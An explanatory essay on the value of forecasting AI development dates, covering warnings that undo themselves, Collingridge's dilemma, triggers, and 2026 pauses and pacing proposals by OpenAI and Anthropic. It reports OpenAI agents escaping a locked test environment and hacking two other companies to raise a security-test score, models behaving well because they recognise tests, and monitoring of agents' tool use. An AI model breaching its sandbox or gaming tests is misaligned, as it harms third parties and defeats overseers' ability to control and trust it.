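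Forecasters could try to correct for all this by exaggerating or understating their views, but that works only while people trust them. Readers who notice will start to discount what they read, as Benjamin Todd already advises them to do with promises from AI company leaders. When either of two forecasts would prove accurate if published, a forecaster can choose the one that leads to the better outcome without lying. But this works only if most of the audience follows the same forecast. The chip industry had a single forecast, Moore's law, which a trade association turned into a schedule, whereas AI companies and governments can choose among dozens of forecasts that disagree by decades.

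Kokotajlo has since tried to describe an outcome he would like people to bring about. On a Lawfare podcast, he discussed "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China avoid a race by being very open with each other about AI research. A detailed account of restraint might make it easier for each government to believe that the other would cooperate. There is no evidence yet that the scenario has moved either government toward cooperation.

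### Warnings that work look wrong

In the Bible, the prophet Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed. Its people repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is angry that his prediction has failed. Anyone who forecasts a disaster in order to prevent it also risks looking wrong if the warning works.

Ordinary scoring makes this worse. Suppose a disaster is 80 percent likely if nobody acts and 10 percent likely if the government does. One forecaster warns of an 80 percent chance, and a complacent one says 10 percent.

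| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Government acts | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who says 80% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Forecaster who says 10% | 0.09 | 0.65 |

If a government heeds a warning and prevents the disaster, the forecaster who gave the warning scores very badly and the complacent forecaster scores very well. Officials have a similar problem, because voters see the cost of a precaution but not the disaster it prevented. After a few such successes, people may stop believing the officials and the forecaster who warned them.

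A warning can also get undeserved credit when it backfires. If a politician warns that a rival country is about to arm itself and persuades the government to arm first, the rival may well arm in response. The warning then looks wise, although it may have caused what it predicted. The same could happen with a warning about an AI race.

If no disaster follows a precaution, that is not evidence that the warning was right either. Suppose we don't know whether the forecaster in the table was right, or whether the chance of disaster was 10 percent all along and the government's action made no difference. Under both theories, the chance of disaster is 10 percent once the government has acted, so if none follows, we should be exactly as unsure as before. Forecasters who were wrong can therefore claim that their warning worked, and we can't refute them from the outcome alone.

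Programmers warned that the "millennium bug" would make many computers fail in the year 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People disagreed about whether the repairs were the reason. Countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But the comparison is imperfect, because those countries often depended less on old computers and could use software that others had already fixed.

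Few people think that Molina and Rowland were wrong about CFCs, even though the ozone layer survived. Scientists understand the chemistry well enough to calculate what would have happened without limits on CFCs. In 2009 a team led by a NASA scientist simulated that world and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. Nobody can simulate nearly as reliably how AI would have developed if no one had warned about it.

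If no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, some people will say the forecasters were wrong, and others will say their warnings helped. The forecasters could make this dispute easier to settle by stating now what would count as a substantial slowdown and how long a delay they would expect it to cause. For example, they could specify a particular cut in the computing power that leading companies use for training. If no company makes such a cut and the milestone still hasn't arrived, the forecasters could not credit their warnings.

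## When to act on a forecast

Anyone who receives a forecast of a major AI development has to decide whether to act now or wait for better evidence. A technology gets harder to change once people depend on it, which is a reason to act early even when forecasters keep changing their dates and waiting looks sensible.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, an academic at Aston University, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects of a new technology appear only after companies have put it into products and many people use them. By then other technologies depend on it, and changing it means changing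 them too. For example, a town can easily refuse its first petrol station, but it can't easily do without petrol stations once everyone has moved to suburbs that they can reach only by car.

Better forecasts ease the dilemma only if they reveal a technology's effects, and AI forecasts mostly give dates. Hinton predicted roughly when software would read scans as well as radiologists, but he was wrong about what would then happen to radiologists. Even a correct forecast of harm can come late. When Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, about a decade before anyone found the hole in the ozone layer, millions of refrigerators already relied on the chemicals.

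Collingridge doubted that people would ever predict the social effects of technology well enough. He called the usual situation "ignorance", because people often can't list the possible harms, let alone give them probabilities. He recommended favoring decisions that are easy to reverse, so that people can still change a technology after it is in wide use.

Suppose a government agency can automate its decisions on benefit claims in two ways. Dismissing all its caseworkers would save 30, but rebuilding the old system would cost 100 if the software did serious harm. Keeping a small trained staff would save only 20, but going back would cost 10. The second option is better on average if the chance of serious harm is above one in nine, so the agency can choose without knowing what the harm would be or when it would appear. A rough probability is much easier to judge than a date, though Collingridge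 might have objected even to the probability.

His remedy has limits for AI because some decisions can't be reversed. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies. Competition can also make a decision hard to reverse, since a company that has replaced its programmers with AI may not survive rehiring them while its rivals keep using AI. The remedy is therefore mainly a reason to be slow to take the few steps that are hard to undo.

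Two bills in the US Congress would be useful whether superhuman AI arrived in 2027 or 2047, because they would make it easier to reverse course. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to shut their systems down. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if that development posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

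### When a date is worth knowing

Other decisions do depend on a date, and it is possible to calculate how much a better forecast would be worth. Suppose preparing for a milestone costs 10 and saves 50 if the milestone arrives before 2028. If $p$ is the chance that it does, preparing pays on average when

$$50p > 10,$$

which means when $p$ is above 20 percent. An official who starts with a forecast of 40 percent should prepare, and can expect a net gain of 10.

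Now suppose forecasters publish a new study. If it raises the forecast to 70 percent, the official still prepares, so the study doesn't change the decision. If it lowers the forecast to 10 percent, the official should cancel the preparations. They would have cost 10 and saved only 5 on average, so the study is worth 5 in that case.

Nobody knows in advance which result the study will have. If forecasts of 70 and 10 percent are equally likely, the study is worth 2.5 on average. A study that could only move the forecast to 55 or 25 percent would be worth nothing to this official.

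Even certainty has limited value. An official who knew whether the milestone would arrive in time would prepare only in the 40 percent of cases where it does, gaining 40 each time, or 16 on average. Preparing without knowing gains 10 on average, so certainty adds 6. The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts.

| Current forecast | Best action | Average gain | Average gain with certainty | Value of certainty |
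|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Don't prepare | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | Either | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 40% | Prepare | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 70% | Prepare | 25 | 28 | 3 |
| 95% | Prepare | 37.5 | 38 | 0.5 |

Information is most useful to someone whose forecast is near the threshold, because they could easily be making the wrong choice. The threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the savings. If preparing cost 10 and saved only 20, it would be worthwhile only above 50 percent, and the official whose forecast is 40 percent should do nothing. Finding out how well a preparation works can therefore matter as much as finding out when the milestone will arrive.

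The official could also wait until the outcome is certain. Suppose that takes a year, and preparing a year late saves 35 instead of 50. Waiting then gains $0.4 \times (35-10) = 10$ on average, the same as preparing now. If the delay reduced the savings further, the official would do better to prepare now. Real forecasts never become certain in advance, so waiting is worth even less in practice.

How long it takes to prepare determines which differences in dates matter. A hospital deciding how many radiologists to train needs to look a decade ahead, so it matters a great deal whether a milestone will arrive in 2028 or 2045, but not whether it will arrive in 2027 or 2028.

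### The argument over more timing work

People who worry about AI disagree about whether to spend more time forecasting dates. The head of PauseAI US, a group that lobbies for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, thinks most of this work is pointless. The head argues that people have known for at least two years that a catastrophe is too likely and too close, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with. The head has also seen people drop projects that might have had their greatest effect in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse.

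Hardly any study would change the mind of someone already sure that a pause is worthwhile, just as hardly any could bring the official at 70 percent below the threshold. Other people have different thresholds. A preparation that costs 30 and saves 50 is worthwhile only if the forecast is above 60 percent. The study that moves the forecast from 40 percent to either 10 or 70 is also worth 2.5 to an official considering this preparation, because a result of 70 would persuade them to go ahead. The total value of a published forecast is the sum of what it is worth to each of its readers.

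Defenders of timing work also say it has brought AI to the attention of people in government who would otherwise be working on something else. That is plausible, but, as with *AI 2027*, the attention is much easier to document than any effect on decisions.

Even the case for slowing AI development depends on timing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could now greatly reduce the danger. If companies and governments can delay AI only for a limited time, a good forecast would help them choose when to do it.

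The philosopher Toby Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates. Early in 2026, his median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. He warns officials against using this uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date they like. He also warns them against waiting until it is gone, when only crude measures will be left. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk are neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field.

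His own example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving before then, so the book would keep 80 percent of its value. A book that was otherwise twice as good as his best short-term project would still be the better choice. That conclusion depends on the forecast. Someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project's November dates who put the chance at 60 percent should choose the short-term project, because the book would keep only 40 percent of its value.

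Timing work is still needed under Ord's approach, but precision matters less, and forecasters probably can't supply it anyway. Timing work is most useful when it helps people tell whether a development is years or decades away, because many slow projects depend on that. The campaigner is right that another attempt to decide between 2027 and 2028 will change few plans.

### Triggers instead of dates

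People can avoid relying on a date by agreeing in advance to act when they observe a particular capability. Such a trigger works whether the capability appears next year or in ten years. It also leaves less to argue about at the time, because people have already decided what to do.

OpenAI has used a trigger of this kind. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, where previously it had done so only during training and tests. Another of its triggers depends on behaviour. If monitors raise a serious alert, staff must pause the training run or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Fortune's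 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A perfect trigger would be as valuable as certainty to the official in the earlier example, who would prepare only when the milestone was coming. But a trigger may not give enough warning. If it does so in a fraction $w$ of the cases where the milestone arrives, waiting for it gains $16w$ on average, compared with 10 for preparing now. Waiting is better only if the trigger works in more than five-eighths of those cases.

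A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a certain time horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months. A response that takes three months has to start when the horizon is 56 percent of the dangerous level. One that takes a year has to start at 10 percent, when the danger may still look remote. If progress became twice as fast, the one-year response would have to start at 1 percent. People who use a trigger therefore still need to forecast the rate of progress, even though they don't need to forecast a date.

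The company that would lose money if AI has crossed the threshold is also usually the one that decides whether it has. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, as a cautious company should, but it made the judgement itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write requirements for them that a determined company couldn't game.

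### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 several AI companies tried to influence the timing of AI directly. OpenAI was the first to do so, after an accident. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had long favoured rapid progress.

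In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on its latest models for two weeks. The company used the time to secure its research systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller ones. In September it paused again, stopping both the training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the second pause came "at a real competitive cost".

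These pauses are clear examples of control over timing. The company owned the computers and paused without needing anyone's permission or a forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive.

There is no evidence that the pauses slowed AI as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. The pauses were also short. If a two-week pause delayed all of OpenAI's progress by two weeks, its best time horizon would be about 8 percent shorter than otherwise. Measurements of time horizons are far too uncertain for anyone to detect that difference.

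The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than its August pause did. The pause lasted two weeks, which is 4 percent of a year. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so the same computers can do about 17 percent less of that work for as long as the monitoring continues.

### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Senior executives signed too (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the aim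 and said that the world may at some point need to slow AI down.

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A company that stops alone loses customers and may change little. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on limits among themselves, but government can solve this by imposing limits on all of them at once.

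The letter is close to Collingridge's advice, because it calls for the ability to slow AI development later without assuming that anyone knows when that will be necessary. The tools it proposes would take time to build, and they would not slow anything until a government decided to use them.

### Amodei's plans

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, he feared, a group of agents like OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that the United States seek an understanding with China.

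Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Trump disagreed, and two days later called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The Speaker of the House said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The administration's position has since shifted a little. Amodei says that a later White House agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, recommends that companies admit evaluators, and that the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

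Amodei (2026) outlines a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, but still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Leading companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a model could cross only if its safety had improved to match, but Amodei suggests no values for them. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

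The waiting period would delay progress by less than its length, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. Suppose each new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the last. In 90 days with the old model they would do what takes 60 days with the new one, so the rule costs them 30 days. In general, a wait of $W$ days costs

$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days, where $s$ is the speed-up from the new model. Over six generations of models, the proposed law would delay progress by four to six months.

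Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version with a 14-day wait, which on the same assumptions adds up to four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow to 85. The comparison is fair for the 14-day wait, but the longer wait in the proposed law could be significant if the forecasts for 2027 are right, because half a year is a large part of the time left.

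Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. If that delayed everything by six weeks, Anthropic's best time horizon would be about 23 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been. The true effect is probably smaller. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

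Outsiders can't check the delay, as a sceptical software engineer points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and the company released new models in September and November. He still believes Anthropic moved something, because it told investors about the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would be illegal.

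The plan gives the main power to act to Congress and then to a regulator, and neither has used it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead.

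David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares and can afford evaluators and waiting periods far more easily than a new company could. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but one that caught up with the leaders would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival.

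Regulatory capture affects who benefits from a law, but a law that kept out competitors could still slow AI down. The greater danger is that the companies would get thresholds set so high that they were never met, and the law would not slow AI at all. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October. It would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. That is a much weaker power than the one in Amodei's essay six weeks later.

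Competition with China limits how much even a willing government would slow AI development. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. The AI Futures Project measured that lead at about seven months, which leaves little room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If officials always want a larger lead, they will never slow down. They could avoid this by naming a figure now and slowing down once the lead reaches it.

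### Limits measured by perplexity

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different kind of limit, in which companies would agree not to go beyond certain levels of "perplexity" until they can better understand and monitor their models. He expects AI to contribute to fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027. Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea and argued for limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes.

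Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of four means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's own figures, published on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8.

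Loss has an advantage as a trigger because developers could use scaling laws to predict that a planned run would cross a limit, whereas they often discover a dangerous ability only after training. A limit on loss also accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 AI safety law.

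Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of several OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index.

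| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as Naam found for Epoch's version, o3 could handle tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4o could. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed almost three years of progress. Loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so a limit might have more effect now.

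Kaplan also argues that companies would find ways to game the measure. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing results, because they divide text into pieces differently and test on different material.

His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Some evidence suggests this would be a bad trade. On Anthropic's automated tests of misbehaviour, where lower scores are better, its larger recent models did better than its smaller ones, with 2.67 for Fable 5.2 and 3.19 for Haiku 5.5. But Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the larger ones may have scored better partly because they are better at behaving well for a test.

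He would rather combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a limit that suits its own models, but OpenAI's figures support his main criticism whatever his motives. He also concedes to Pachocki that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

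Under this proposal, each company would control its own limits. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki did not specify the safety milestone that would let companies go further, or who would verify it. He also set no initial limit, so the proposal cannot have slowed anything down yet.

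### How anyone would know that progress had slowed

The best evidence so far on whether the calls for a slowdown had any effect is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's pace of development had doubled. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the study was under way when Amodei published his September essay, so Anthropic was speeding up when it called for a slowdown. The study can't tell us whether the company's later measures failed, because METR finished its work in October and Anthropic announced its delay and its 14-day rule at the end of November.

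Even a large slowdown in AI progress would take a long time to show up in public measures. Suppose every company halved its pace, so that time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. After a year, the best horizon would be about three times its starting length, rather than the ten times expected from the old trend. Under the assumptions used earlier for trend forecasts, the typical error after a year is a factor of two, so a shortfall of this size could easily be chance. The shortfall would take about two years to reach twice the typical error.

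Evaluators inside the companies could find out much sooner, because they can see which training runs have started and what each model is doing. Anthropic has begun to admit them and OpenAI has promised to. Mowshowitz thinks neither is giving them as much access as an employee has, mainly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether Anthropic is keeping to its 14-day rule, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone is checking. An evaluator who published the planned and actual start dates of each large training run could settle the argument about Anthropic's six weeks without revealing how the company trains its models.
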